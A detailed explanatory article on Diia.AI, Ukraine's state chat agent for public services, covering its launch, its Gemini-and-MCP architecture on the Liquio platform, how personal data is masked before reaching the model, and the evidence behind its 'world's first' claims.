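# How the Diia.AI agent delivers Ukrainian state services through chat

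## Diia and its services before the chat agent, 2020 to August 2025

Diia.AI is the Ukrainian government's chat agent for public services. People write to it in ordinary language, and it either explains how to get a service or starts the service for them. It is part of Diia, the state's platform for digital documents and public services, which has a website (the Diia portal) and a mobile app (the Diia app). The agent opened on the portal on 1 September 2025, as Kyrychenko (2025) reported in *New Diia.AI tool brings artificial intelligence help to Ukraine's e-government portal*, and the Ministry of Digital Transformation added it to the app on 14 May 2026. By then, Diia had been issuing official documents through menus and forms for years. The government added the chat alongside those menus and did not have to rebuild the systems behind them.

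"Diia" is the Ukrainian word for "action" and also a contraction of *Derzhava i Ya*, "the State and Me". The government presented the brand in September 2019 and launched the app in February 2020. According to Diia's official description, the Ministry of Digital Transformation is the portal's holder under a Cabinet of Ministers resolution of 4 December 2019. The technical administrator is a state enterprise under the ministry, also named DIIA, which develops the software, buys the hardware and protects the data. The 2025 budget for all this was UAH 736.5 million, a figure the ministry gave to Komersant Ukrainian for *More than 37 million requests in a year*. The portal runs on Liquio, a low-code platform on which developers assemble services largely from standard parts. The IT company Kitsoft makes Liquio, according to *Diia.AI*, an article by the industry association Digital State UA.

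### The portal and the app

The Diia app first held digital versions of documents that people already carried, such as the ID card, driving licence and vehicle registration certificate. Since August 2021, the digital passport has had the same legal force inside Ukraine as the physical one. The app later added services, many of them in response to emergencies. These included COVID certificates in 2021, then payments to displaced people and compensation claims for damaged housing after the full-scale invasion of 2022.

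The portal came to offer more services than the app. It had about 50 at the end of 2020 and more than 150 shortly before Diia.AI opened, when Apolitical, a platform for public servants, published the Diia team's own account of the project. The app then had about 65 services and 33 digital documents. It had more users, however, with 22.9 million people compared with just over 6 million accounts on the portal.

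Dmytro Ovcharenko, technical director of the ministry's AI centre, gave almost the same numbers in the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025), published that October. He said the portal had 6 million users a year and the mobile app more than 22 million. His 6 million refers to yearly users, while the earlier account's refers to registered accounts, which include people who signed up and never came back. By either measure, the app had between three and four times the portal's audience, and Ovcharenko called the move to mobile the biggest challenge for that reason. The ministry would try out its agent on the portal, which had more services than the app but fewer users.

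These counts have since risen. In May 2026, deputy minister Valeriia Koval put them at over 24 million for the app and over 7 million for the portal in *What every government can learn from Ukraine's AI-powered public services*, and equated them with more than 70% of citizens over 14. The latest count for the app, from UNITED24 Media's *Kyiv Beats Berlin and Paris as Ukraine Ranks Second in Europe*, is 24.8 million.

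A Kyiv International Institute of Sociology survey found that 59% of Ukrainians received state services online in 2025, and 48% did so through the Diia app or portal, as dev.ua reported in *Every second Ukrainian uses digital government services*. The Diia Support Project, which the United Nations Development Programme runs with Swedish money, commissioned the survey, so it is not fully independent. The 48% and the 70% figure for Diia users could both be right, because someone who opens the app only to show a driving licence is a user but has not received a service.

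The same survey asked people why they had used no state e-services that year. Their reasons included having no need, lacking the skills, distrusting electronic services and having no device with internet access, according to UNDP's *Як українці користувалися електронними послугами та інтернетом у 2025 році* (2026), an infographic on how Ukrainians used e-services and the internet. Among people under 30, 96% go online every day, compared with 47% of those over 70.

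### Ordering a document from a menu

Many Diia services depend on state registries, which are official databases such as those of taxpayers or residents. The portal fills in form fields with data from these registries and checks the form for gaps, so users type little. These services put information the state already holds into a document that an employer, a bank or another public office will accept.

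Two such documents, the residence extract and the income certificate, recur in the history of Diia.AI. A residence extract is a copy of a person's register entry that shows where they have registered as living. Some English-language sources call it a residency certificate. People need one when they apply for a job or open a bank account, according to the Eastern Europe Foundation's *A new service has appeared* (2022). An income certificate is an official statement of a person's recorded income, its sources, and the taxes and military levy withheld from it. The State Tax Service issues it from its register of individual taxpayers.

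Before the agent, a person who wanted an income certificate logged in to the portal, found the service, entered the period the certificate should cover and sent the request. They received a notice when the certificate was ready and downloaded it from their account on the portal. The State Tax Service's brochure on the certificate, *Довідка про доходи*, describes both this process and the older paper application. Applying on paper meant taking an identity document and a form to a tax office, or sending a registered letter. Anyone sending a representative also needed a notarised power of attorney.

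The residence extract became available on the portal in 2022. Once a person has proved their identity electronically, the State Migration Service's information system produces the extract through the state's data exchange system, according to the Migration Service's *Extract from the register of the territorial community will be formed* (2022). A QR code on the document lets whoever receives it check the contents against the same system. When the service was announced that June, extracts reflected the local registers as they stood on 23 February 2022, the day before the invasion, so a person who had registered a new address since then would presumably have got an extract showing their old address.

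Getting a residence extract on the portal took three actions and about a minute, according to Sheredeha's *An excerpt of the place of residence can now be obtained*. In the app, a user opened "Services", then "References and extracts", then "Residence extract", ordered the document and waited a few minutes, as the State Migration Service describes in *"Certificate of registration" is no longer needed*. Parents could also order an extract for a child. On the portal, they had to enter the series and number of the birth certificate, and the document appears only if the child is in the register, according to the Eastern Europe Foundation's *Child's residence register extract* (2023).

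These services were already quick to use, and a chat could save perhaps seconds for someone who knew what the document was called and where it was in the menu. Choosing the right one of 150 services for a problem came first and was harder, and a menu gives limited help with that.

### Chatbots, agents and the support desk

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text until it can interpret a message and write a reply. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are familiar examples. The model composes each reply afresh, so the same question can get different answers. A chatbot is any program that converses with people in text, whether its replies come from a fixed script or a language model. An agent uses a language model and can also start actions in other software.

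Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, makes the same distinction between a chatbot and an agent in *Diia.AI*, an op-ed from the launch week. A chatbot answers a question about income certificates, while an agent that receives the message "I need an income certificate" starts the order, and the document appears in the user's account. A chatbot's mistake leaves a person misinformed, but an agent can start the wrong procedure in that person's name.

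In June 2025, Diia's support desk added a chatbot called the AI consultant, which is a separate product from Diia.AI. According to Medvedok's *More than half of the requests in "Diia" are already processed*, the chatbot was based on ChatGPT and answered help queries in Telegram, Viber and Facebook Messenger. It relied on Diia's internal knowledge base and received questions without personal data. At first it covered about 45 popular services, which accounted for about 65% of support requests. Former support agents, retrained as "AI trainers", checked its answers and updated the knowledge base.

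In its first month, the consultant closed 52% of 53,500 requests without a human operator, according to dev.ua's *52% of user questions in the "Diia" contact center are answered*. This fits Medvedok's figure of just over 27,000 closed. The share had risen to 85% when the consultant passed half a million dialogues, as dev.ua reported in *AI consultant "Diia" independently conducted over 500,000 dialogues with citizens*. At a million dialogues it was about 90%, and the consultant covered more than 165 services, according to UNN's *AI consultant processed 90% of requests in Diia without operator involvement*. UNN also reports that the consultant asks at the end of each dialogue whether the person has got an answer, and that it passes unusual cases to an operator.

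All these percentages come from the ministry or Diia itself, and they measure workload by counting dialogues that ended without an operator. A person who gave up halfway might count the same as one who got a correct answer, and neither Medvedok nor UNN reports an error rate. Denys Korovin, an AI product manager at the ministry, claims in the abstract of a conference talk, *AI as a Product*, that the team automated 90% of requests without a fall in customer satisfaction, but the abstract gives no scores.

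Another tool drafts replies for support operators to send or edit. In its first few weeks, it handled 16% of the requests that reached operators, Mezha reported in *Artificial intelligence in Diia already handles more than half of support questions*.

| Tool | Who uses it | Where | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consultant | People who contact support | Telegram, Viber and Facebook Messenger at its start | Answers questions or hands over to an operator |
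| AI assistant for operators | Support staff | Inside the support desk | Drafts replies |
| Diia.AI | People who want a state service | Diia portal from September 2025, Diia app from May 2026 | Advises on services and starts some of them |

The ministry has used "AI assistant" for both the operators' drafting tool and Diia.AI, which makes the two easy to confuse. The press has used the term even more loosely. Shostal (2025) applied it to the support desk's results in *In Diia, the AI assistant processed over half of the requests*, a month before Diia.AI opened, and razomua.media reported the consultant's million dialogues under the headline *Diia's AI processed over 1 million requests*. News stories that credit AI in Diia with closing 52%, 85% or 90% of requests are citing support desk figures, which don't measure how well Diia.AI delivers services.

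### The plan for an assistant

In May 2025, a month before the consultant started work, Fedorov announced what became Diia.AI at DOU Day, a large Ukrainian IT conference. The minister argued that a well-designed app had been a leap forward in 2019 and 2020, but AI had since changed what consumers expect, and people now wondered how to use anything that did not look like ChatGPT or Gemini. He concluded that Diia had to become an AI product. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia will have an AI assistant for services* (2025) promised a beta test on the portal in June. The assistant would first answer questions, such as whether a trip abroad required a certain certificate, and later carry out whole services. Fedorov gave the example of a user who writes that a rocket has hit their house. The agent would recognise that the person needs eRestore, the state's compensation programme for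 damaged housing, ask for photographs and send the application to the commission that decides.

dev.ua's *We have completely rethought what we are doing with Diia* has more of the speech. Diia would turn into a chat within six months, Fedorov said there, with the first services in the summer, and a user would be able to write "Send me a certificate of income for 2023" and receive the document. The ministry was still testing what the model would cost to run and how much load the infrastructure could bear. It was also negotiating with a large international company over AI infrastructure located entirely inside Ukraine, because of the military and security risks.

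Fedorov also argued that many users did not know about half of the services on the platform, and that the number of services would only grow once businesses could offer theirs there too, as Scroll.media reports in *Diia to Become an AI Agent and Spin Off*. This seems the stronger of the two arguments, since people plausibly have trouble finding services on a portal that has tripled its catalogue in under five years. The claim about expectations is harder to accept as it stands, because Korovin's talk on the support chatbot also covers why people struggle to write prompts and how the team guides them with interfaces that mix chat and other elements. A chat window changes little for people who stay away because they have no device or do not trust electronic services.

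Ovcharenko said in October 2025 that, by the ministry's figures, 20 core services drew 70% of all requests in Diia, so the agent would start with the ten most popular. The portal's full catalogue has more than 150 services. Starting with the most popular makes sense as a way to reach many people with little development work. But people already manage to find those services, so this approach tests ordering by chat and does little to help people find the rest.

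The income certificate, the service that came first, was popular but not among the most requested. Diia handled 1.1 million requests for it in 2023, according to the State Tax Service's *The only state web portal of electronic services*. Between January and 17 April 2025, 381,500 people ordered one through the portal, a pace of roughly 1.3 million a year, according to the State Tax Service's *More than 380 thousand citizens received income certificates through the Diia* (2025). Residence extracts drew about ten times as many requests, 12.8 million in 2025, as razomua.media reports in *Diia 2025*.

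The ministry had already chosen the income certificate as the first service when internal testing began. UNN's *The first AI service in "Diia" will be a certificate of income* describes a plan in which the assistant would first answer questions, then guide people through a service and send certificates, and eventually conduct the entire process. The public beta missed its June date by more than two months. The ministry's announcements do not give a reason, but the abstract of *Houston, We Have a Hallucination*, a Fwdays talk about building Diia.AI, lists some of the obstacles between the first demonstration and a live system. They include hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model produces in fluent prose, and the difficulty of connecting the assistant to old and complicated government registries.

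## An income certificate ordered by chat on the portal, September 2025

Fedorov and the Diia team presented Diia.AI to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy on 1 September 2025, the day it opened on the portal. The income certificate was available immediately, and other services would follow gradually, according to the President of Ukraine's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation Team Presented New Digital Service Projects* (2025). The ministry released the agent as an open beta, an unfinished version that anyone could use for testing. Users could rate each answer in the chat. If they chose "ineffective", they could explain what was wrong in a form, and the team used these comments to adjust the assistant, as Fedorov explained in the launch-week op-ed.

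Kyrychenko reported that Fedorov also promised five more services "very soon". Six months later, the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *A global case study from Google* (2026) still named only the income certificate as a service people could order by chat. The next three services came with the mobile app in May 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Diia.AI on mobile*.

The income certificate was the only service the beta assistant could order, though some launch coverage made it look more capable. Bakun, in *The worldʼs first state AI assistant appeared on the "Diia" portal*, listed opening or closing a sole proprietorship and receiving a "Baby Package" among the things the assistant would help with, but it could only explain those services.

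The ministry built the agent with the state enterprise DIIA, Kitsoft and Google, according to Apolitical's case study of Diia.AI. Kitsoft's chief executive, Oleksandr Iefremov, told Thian in *How low-code sets the foundation for the world's first government AI agent* that Kitsoft connected the agent to Diia's services, while the ministry was responsible for adjusting the agent itself. British and Swiss aid programmes supported the work, according to *AI Assistant on the Diia Portal* (2025) by East Europe Foundation, which runs the Swiss programme.

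### From the message to the certificate

Kitsoft and the ministry have each described parts of what happens after a user writes "I need an income certificate", and the parts fit together like this:

| Stage | What does the work | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Diia's identification system | Confirms who the user is |
| Masking | Diia's own software | Removes personal details from the message |
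| Interpretation | Google's Gemini model | Matches the message to a service |
| Call | Kitsoft's service layer, through the Model Context Protocol | Receives the service's name and inputs |
| Application | Liquio | Creates the application and runs the service |
| Data | State Tax Service's register | Supplies the income and tax records |
| Delivery | Diia portal | Puts the certificate in the user's account and sends an email |

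The user opens the portal, chooses the Diia.AI icon instead of the ordinary search and logs in, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Sets a Global First with AI-Driven Public Services*. The State Enterprise «DIIA» runs an identification system that accepts electronic signatures and BankID, which confirms a person's identity through their bank. The user also consents to the exchange, according to Digital State UA's article on the agent's architecture. Because the login identifies the user, the message does not need to contain a name or a taxpayer number. If the user types these details anyway, Diia's software is meant to remove them before the message reaches the language model.

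That model is Gemini 2.0 Flash, which runs on Google's Vertex AI cloud platform, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (2025). The systems that hold personal data stay on the government's side. Fedorov called this combination a "hybrid infrastructure" in an interview for Google's *A Vision for AI in Government* (2025).

Gemini uses the wording and context of a message to identify what the user wants. Someone who writes "my bank wants proof of what I earned last year" should reach the same service as someone who knows the document's official name. Once the model has chosen a service and supplied the inputs, conventional software handles most of the rest of the order.

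### How the model calls a service

A language model produces only text, which other software has to read and act on, so the two need an agreed format. The AI company Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a standard for this purpose. It gives language models a uniform way to call functions and look up data (GitHub, 2025).

In Diia, MCP tells the model which services are available, what information each one needs and what result the system should return. A description of the income certificate service might look like this. It is invented for illustration, and the real one may differ:

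```
Name:     order_income_certificate
Purpose:  Order an official statement of the user's recorded income
Inputs:   first month of the period
          last month of the period
Result:   application number
          status (accepted or rejected)
```

The model receives descriptions of this kind along with the user's message. If one fits, the model writes the service's name and inputs as short structured text. Diia's software then reads this text and starts the service.

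The invented description has no field for a name or taxpayer number, because Diia can take both from the login. It does require a period, as the ordinary form on the portal does. The request "I need an income certificate" does not include one, so the agent has to ask for it or use a default. Fedorov's earlier example, "Send me a certificate of income for 2023", includes the period.

Iefremov told Thian that MCP lets the agent start only actions that the developers have approved in advance. A user cannot get the agent to order any other service, because no call exists for it. The income certificate was also a fairly safe service to start with. If Gemini misread a message and ordered one by mistake, an unwanted document would appear in the account of the person it described, whereas a mistaken application to close a business would do more harm.

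### From the application to the user's account

The call goes to the service layer, an interface that Kitsoft built on Liquio so that the agent could start services. Liquio creates an application and takes it through the steps of the income certificate service. The data comes from the tax register, presumably through Trembita, the system Ukrainian public bodies use to exchange such data. Thian reports that Trembita has made it simpler to connect services to ministries' records.

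According to Kitsoft, the Diia system generates the certificate automatically. The State Tax Service says it certifies the information with its qualified electronic seal, the digital counterpart of an organisation's stamp. A bank or employer can tell from the seal that the figures come from the tax authority, whether the certificate was ordered from the menu or by chat.

The finished certificate goes to the user's account on the portal. Fedorov describes an email notification that the document is ready, while according to Digital State UA's architecture article, the document itself arrives in both the account and the inbox. The user orders the certificate in the chat but receives it elsewhere, so descriptions of a service delivered "directly in the chat" are slightly imprecise.

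### Looking up records in the chat

A logged-in user could also ask Diia.AI about the state's records on them. These covered business status, tax group, real estate and land, and pension and insurance records, according to the architecture article, which the Lviv IT Cluster also published on 16 December 2025. A sole proprietor's tax group, their category in Ukraine's simplified tax system, affects how much tax they pay and how much they may earn. Users could look up at least some of these records from the launch. Digital State UA mentioned property and sole proprietorships when it announced the agent, and Bakun listed the insurance record, which shows the periods of insured work that count towards a pension.

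The lookups give people information in the chat. This is useful for someone filling in a form, who might need their tax group but no official proof of it. The income certificate is a sealed document that they can hand to someone else.

Lookups are harder to build than general advice because their answers contain personal data. According to Kitsoft, the model receives only an abstract version of the question, such as "the user needs information about a tax group", and writes a reply without the personal data. Diia then adds that data on its own side, and only the logged-in user sees the completed answer.

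This arrangement limits what the chat can do with the data. Gemini could explain what tax groups are, and Diia could insert the user's own group into the reply, but Gemini would write the explanation without access to that information. If the user asked whether their group suited a planned business, they would have to state the group themselves, or Diia's developers would have to write a rule for that question in conventional software.

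### Whether the agent searches registries

Many sources describe Diia.AI as accessing state databases itself. On launch day, the East Europe Foundation wrote that "the assistant accesses registries independently". Digital State UA wrote that "the AI will automatically retrieve the necessary data from registers". Apolitical's case study also describes the assistant connecting to government databases and retrieving the citizen's information.

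These descriptions are correct if "the assistant" means everything behind the chat window, including Liquio and the services that run on it, but not if it means only the language model. Iefremov told Thian that the service layer prevents the agent from directly accessing state registries or the internal logic of the services. Gemini's output can lead to a registry query, but Diia's systems make the query and handle the results.

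The division also determines which errors are possible. Gemini can misread a message, pick an unsuitable service or fill in the wrong year. It should not be able to miscopy an income figure, since the figures go from the tax register to the certificate without passing through the model. A wrong figure in the register would still appear on the certificate, as it would if the person had ordered from the menu. This account relies on the builders' description of their design, and an outside test would be stronger evidence.

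### Why the existing services did not need rebuilding

Volodymyr Sichka, Kitsoft's chief technology officer, says in the company's *How AI and low-code transform public service development* that work on what became Liquio started in 2019, when Kitsoft had to choose between coding each public service separately and building a common platform for them. On Liquio, developers draw the steps of a service as a diagram in a standard notation called BPMN, then configure ready-made connections to other systems. When one client asks for a function that other services could use, Kitsoft adds it to the platform. Sichka says this cuts the time needed to launch a service from 6–12 months to 1–1.5 months, though these are the company's own figures for its own product.

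The developers had no chat agent in mind in 2019, but their approach suited one. An MCP description needs a service's inputs and result, and Liquio already stored each service in a standard form. Iefremov told Thian that this way "it's clear what is the input of the service". Kitsoft could therefore build one service layer on top of the platform and connect services to it. If programmers had written every service separately, each would probably have needed its own connection to the agent.

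Liquio could also supply much of what a chat order requires after the call. The version Kitsoft later released as open source has separate modules for identification, notifications, file storage and document generation. A service that already used such modules could keep using them whether an application came from a form or from the agent.

Connecting a service to the agent still took a good deal of work. The team redesigned each service around the way people might ask for it in conversation, according to Apolitical's case study. In the Ministry of Digital Transformation's October interview, Ovcharenko listed integration with registries among the greatest challenges, along with scaling the architecture, managing the load and security. The delay to the five promised services suggests that this work was slower than the ministry had expected, or that the ministry gave priority to the mobile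 app. Liquio's standard design saved the developers from rebuilding the portal, but it did not make all 150 services available to order by chat.

### Liquio and Diia.Engine

Apolitical's case study places Diia.AI "within Diia.Engine", which conflicts with Kitsoft's account. Diia.Engine is a different low-code platform. Public bodies use it to create and manage state registries and online services, according to Interoperable Europe, the European Commission's portal for digital public services. The ministry developed it with the State Special Communications Agency and the state enterprise Ukrainian Special Systems, according to the Ukrainian policy organisation BRDO. Diia.Engine runs 54 systems in 25 Ukrainian agencies, according to Digital State UA's *Diia.Engine recognized by the EU as a leading GovTech innovation*.

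Liquio and Diia.Engine are easy to confuse because both are low-code, open-source platforms that serve the Ukrainian state, and Diia.Engine shares part of its name with the portal. The evidence that the portal runs on Liquio is better because it comes from both Kitsoft and Digital State UA, whose *Liquio Listed* names the Diia portal among the projects that use Liquio. The Apolitical case study, written with acknowledged help from AI, probably mixes up the two platforms. A service on Liquio could draw data from a registry that an agency had built with Diia.Engine, but Diia.AI would still start the service through Liquio.

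A third name, LiquioAI, refers to a later EU-funded project to build a conversational assistant that public administrations in Ukraine and the EU could use. It connects to Liquio through MCP, much as Diia.AI does. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists its starting point as level 4 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, meaning that developers have validated the technology in a laboratory. The plan is to reach level 6 or 7 through pilots in Belgium, Ukraine or another participating country. Kitsoft's design may therefore spread beyond Diia, but this more general version still has to go through those pilots.

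### The "world's first" claim

On launch day, Fedorov claimed that Ukraine was the first country to use AI to help provide public services, Kyrychenko reported. This cannot be right, since the ministry itself acknowledged that Estonia, Singapore and the United Kingdom already had AI assistants. Fedorov also made a narrower claim, that Diia.AI was the first national AI agent to both answer questions and provide a service in the chat. Zelenskyy more cautiously called it "one of the world's first AI assistants" able to find services, check information from registers or order a certificate. UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine* includes both the president's wording and the ministry's.

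The narrow claim depends on the difference between advising and acting. Like the ministry, GovInsider's *Ukraine launches world’s first government AI agent* says that Estonia, Singapore and the UK already had assistants for government platforms, but that Diia.AI could complete a request and deliver an official document. Digital State UA adds France and Japan to the countries with assistants. These comparisons don't name the assistants or describe what each could do, so a reader cannot check them case by case. They also omit simpler chatbots, which can follow a fixed script and place an order without a language model if someone connects them to the right system.

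Even so, the narrow claim is plausible for a national agent that is built on a language model and can order an official document. GovInsider reports that Synapxe, Singapore's national health technology agency, had recently announced plans for its own agent, which would help people book appointments through the HealthHub app.

Official-looking confirmations of the claim support it less than they appear to. On 4 November 2025, at the WINWIN Summit in Kyiv, the World Record Book, an organisation separate from Guinness World Records, recognised Diia.AI as the first AI assistant to provide public services at the national level. It placed the achievement in its "First Time" and "Inventions" categories, according to UNN's *World Record*. Certificates went to Fedorov, to the president of the East Europe Foundation, and to Swiss and British diplomats whose governments had supported the project. UNN's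 report relies on the ministry and does not explain how the organisation looked for earlier systems in other countries. The OECD's *Diia AI Assistant* (2025), an entry in its database of AI policies, repeats the phrase "world's first", but Ukraine's national contact point added the entry.

The European prize is better evidence of quality, though it doesn't show who was first. Public Sector Tech Watch, a European Commission observatory, gives its Best Cases Awards to public administrations that apply for them. Diia.AI won the 2025 award for services to citizens at the SEMIC conference in Copenhagen that November. Digital State UA's *Diia.AI Named Europe’s Top GovTech Solution for Citizens* presents this as recognition of the best innovation in that category in Europe, while Kitsoft omits the category and calls the agent Europe's best GovTech solution. Vienna's city administration won another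 category, services between public bodies, with an internal AI platform for its staff, according to Interoperable Europe's *WienKI*.

Under the published rules for the following year's award, impact and the process of testing and implementation each count for 25% of the score, the ability to work with other systems for 20%, and innovative use of technology for 10%. Being first in the world earns no points. The judges accept pilots and consider expected results as well as achieved ones, according to Interoperable Europe's *Best Cases Award*. If the 2025 judges also followed that last rule, it would matter for a product as new as Diia.AI. Entries for 2025 closed on 15 September, according to Living-in.EU's *Deadline extended*, so the ministry had at most two weeks of public use to report when it applied.

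## Keeping personal data from the model and filtering hostile requests, September 2025 to May 2026

Everyone who uses Diia.AI logs in as themselves, and they often ask about their own income, property or family. A commercial model on Google's servers interprets their messages. European partners and cybersecurity experts feared that Ukrainians' personal data would get into a language model and stay there for good, according to dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us*. Oleksandr Bornyakov, the acting minister of digital transformation, told the DOU Day conference in May 2026 that the ministry could not have launched the agent without software to prevent this.

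Ukraine's economy ministry avoided the problem by running its model in a Ukrainian data centre. It uses AI to check applications for veterinary licences in ePermit, a service on the same Diia portal. The ministry told Google that AI in Ukrainian public services must run in a closed infrastructure, with no cloud and no calls to outside systems, according to Google DeepMind's *The Ministry of Economy, Ecology and Agriculture of Ukraine digitizes licensing process*. The ministry therefore installed Gemma, an open Google model that organisations can run on their own hardware.

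Diia.AI uses a cloud, so the rule may be narrower than the economy ministry describes, perhaps covering only systems that process personal data. ePermit's model needs to see names, dates and ID numbers to compare them across an applicant's documents. Diia.AI's model can usually pick the right service without knowing who is asking. If this difference explains why the two ministries chose different designs, the legal case for using Google's cloud depends on how well Diia hides personal details.

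### Diia's servers and Google's cloud

Part of the system runs on the state's own servers, inside what Fedorov calls Diia's "secure perimeter", and handles logins, user accounts and connections to state registries. The other part is Gemini on Vertex AI, a Google platform that organisations use to build Google's models into their own software. According to the OECD entry that Ukraine submitted, registry data does not go to the cloud.

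The Ministry of Digital Transformation, summarising a Google case study, calls the part between the two halves a gateway. Every message passes through it on the way to Gemini, and Diia can remove or replace personal details there, a step known as masking.

Keeping everything on servers in Ukraine would have left the data under national control but also exposed to missile strikes. In *Ukrainian cyber resilience in focus* (2026), the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine credits Google's cloud with protecting other government data from Russian missile strikes and from cyberattacks on physical infrastructure.

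### One message from start to finish

Suppose a user types, "I am Olena Kovalenko, tax number 1234567890. I need an income certificate for 2025 for my bank." The person, the number and the details of the format below are invented. Olena did not need to give her name or tax number, but someone used to paper forms might well include them.

Diia's software searches the message for personal details. It can recognise a ten-digit tax number by its pattern. To find a name, it needs a list of names or a small model trained to spot them. It replaces each detail with a placeholder and keeps the originals on Diia's side:

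```
PERSON_1     = Olena Kovalenko
TAX_NUMBER_1 = 1234567890
```

Gemini then receives "I am PERSON_1, tax number TAX_NUMBER_1. I need an income certificate for 2025 for my bank." The message still includes the document and the year, which are all Gemini needs. Gemini returns a call to the income certificate service for January to December 2025 and a sentence for the user, perhaps "PERSON_1, I have ordered your certificate for 2025."

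Diia's software looks up PERSON_1 and puts the name back before Olena sees the sentence. It should use the identity from her login for the order and ignore the number she typed. Otherwise, someone could get a neighbour's income certificate by typing the neighbour's tax number.

Placeholders of this kind are common in commercial software. The automation software company UiPath uses ones such as "person_1" and "email_1", according to its *PII masking*.

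### Four accounts of masking

The example follows Apolitical's case study, which describes placeholders. Kitsoft, the ministry and Bornyakov each describe the process differently:

| Account | What happens to personal details | What Gemini receives | What happens to the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsoft | Diia removes them completely | The "essence" of the request | Diia adds personal data locally |
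| Ministry of Digital Transformation, on Google's case study | A gateway keeps "raw" personal data from the model | Anonymised information | Not described |
| Bornyakov, in dev.ua | Intermediary software encrypts them | Encoded data | The software decodes it |
| Apolitical | Diia swaps them for neutral placeholders | The request with placeholders | A government layer matches it to the right person |

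According to all four accounts, Gemini does not receive personal details in readable form. All but the ministry's summary also say that Diia puts personal data into the reply afterwards. The accounts differ on whether anything replaces the details while Gemini handles the request.

Whether the software deletes names or replaces them with labels hardly matters for an income certificate, but it matters more when a message mentions two people, such as a parent and a child. If the software deletes both names, Gemini may be unable to tell who needs the document. Labels such as PERSON_1 and PERSON_2 keep the two people distinct.

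Kitsoft's description of what reaches the model is hard to take literally. Digital State UA's architecture article, which gives the company's account, uses the example "the user wants to open a business". To produce that summary, Diia's own software would already have to identify what the user wanted, which is Gemini's function. Gemini also needs the message's wording to do this, so it probably receives most of the original text with the identifiers removed.

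Encrypting the whole message would not work, since Gemini can't interpret encrypted text. Diia could encrypt only a name, which Gemini would copy into its reply for Diia to decrypt, so the encrypted name would serve as a placeholder. Bornyakov was speaking on a conference panel, and dev.ua's English version is a translation, so "encrypts" may be a loose word for substitution.

"Anonymised" is probably too strong. If Diia keeps a list linking placeholders to people, it can reverse the process, and the usual term is then "pseudonymised", which UiPath uses for its own version. EU data protection law still treats pseudonymised information as personal data in the hands of anyone who can link it back to a person. This could matter for Diia.AI because, Apolitical reports, the ministry's AI centre has said it needs to do more documentation and governance work for the system to comply fully with European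 regulations.

The official assurances have also become narrower. In autumn 2025, Digital State UA's *World's first national AI assistant* stated that "no personal data is sent to Gemini". By the app launch in May 2026, the Ministry of Digital Transformation was saying that personal data does not enter the "public Gemini model". EGAP, the Swiss-funded programme that supported the agent, wrote "general Gemini model" in *Diia.AI on smartphones*. Read strictly, both later versions would allow the ministry to send names to a private copy of Gemini. But both also state that only systems inside Diia's perimeter process personal data, which would rule this out if Vertex AI is outside that perimeter. The change looks more like careless wording than a new policy.

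### What masking may miss

A tax number in a chat message is easy to detect unless the user adds spaces or leaves out a digit. Names are harder, particularly in Ukrainian, where their endings change with grammatical case, so "Olena" becomes "Oleny" in a phrase like "Olena's certificate". Some first names are also ordinary words, such as Nadiia (hope) and Vira (faith). Users may also write in Russian, mix the two languages or type in Latin letters.

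A masking tool that works well in English may therefore do badly in Ukrainian. Salesforce, whose business software includes a masking function, tells customers in *Data Masking with Models API* to check that the function supports their language and region. Diia's developers have not described how their software finds names.

Some messages identify a person without containing any identifier. Someone might write that they are the only dentist in a village and that a rocket hit their house on Tuesday. Software could remove the village, but it would have to leave the rocket and the house, because those details show that the person needs eRestore, the compensation programme. Messages about illness, disability or displacement raise the same difficulty. So even if the masking works as designed, some sensitive information will reach Google's servers. The promise that no personal data leaves Diia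 is credible for names, addresses and document numbers, the examples in Digital State UA's architecture article, but less credible for other details a person might reveal.

The software can also remove too much. If it mistook the year 2025 for part of an ID number, the user would have to give Gemini the period again and might complain. Users would not notice if their name had gone through to Google, so complaints are a poor way to find out how often masking fails. A better way would be to have people mark every personal detail in a sample of real messages and count how many the software caught. Neither the ministry nor Kitsoft has given a figure of this kind.

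The simplest protection is for users not to type personal details. When the agent opened, Digital State UA told readers that the agent did not require passport, banking or personal data.

### Storage, training and user feedback

In February 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation said that Gemini processes requests without storing user data or using it for further training. But at the launch, Fedorov had written that the team used people's ratings and comments to "fine-tune the assistant", and Digital State UA had written that the feedback would "train the model".

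Google's terms barred it from training or fine-tuning any model on a customer's data without the customer's permission or instruction, according to Google Cloud's data governance page from October 2025. Users' ratings and comments went to the Diia team. If a user reported that the agent had given wrong advice about a grant, the team could correct the guidance that Gemini works from without training a model on the user's message.

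The two statements would conflict if the team trained its own version of Gemini on people's messages or comments. Google's terms would allow this because the ministry would have given the instruction, but the ministry could no longer say that user data was not used for training. The feedback form is also a risk, because people explain what went wrong in their own words and may well describe their own case.

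The claim about storage also needs qualifying, because the platform around a language model may keep a message after the model has answered it, even though the model itself does not. By default, Vertex AI kept inputs to Gemini for up to 24 hours in the data centre that handled the request to speed up later responses, but customers could switch this off. Google could also log messages to look for abuse, although it exempted customers with an invoiced billing account and allowed others to request an exception.

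The ministry has not said which settings it chose. If it left the default on, Google would have stored masked messages for up to a day, which is a small risk. The current version of these rules, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, uses the platform's new name and keeps both the restriction on training and the 24-hour limit. For some models, Google now also writes data derived from the inputs to encrypted storage by default, whereas it previously described only a cache.

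The assurance about Gemini does not cover how long Diia stores chats on its own servers or who can read them there. Diia has to keep the original details at least until it has restored them in the reply, and the team presumably keeps some conversations to make sense of the feedback.

### Which Gemini, and what "fine-tuned" means

The portal version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which both Fedorov and the ministry named in autumn 2025. The ministry was less specific later, writing "Gemini Flash" in its March 2026 summary of Google's case study and just "Gemini" in its May announcement of the app. The OECD's second entry on the agent still listed 2.0 Flash after an update on 13 April 2026, but it follows Fedorov's September 2025 op-ed almost sentence by sentence, so it is weak evidence of which model the agent was using by then.

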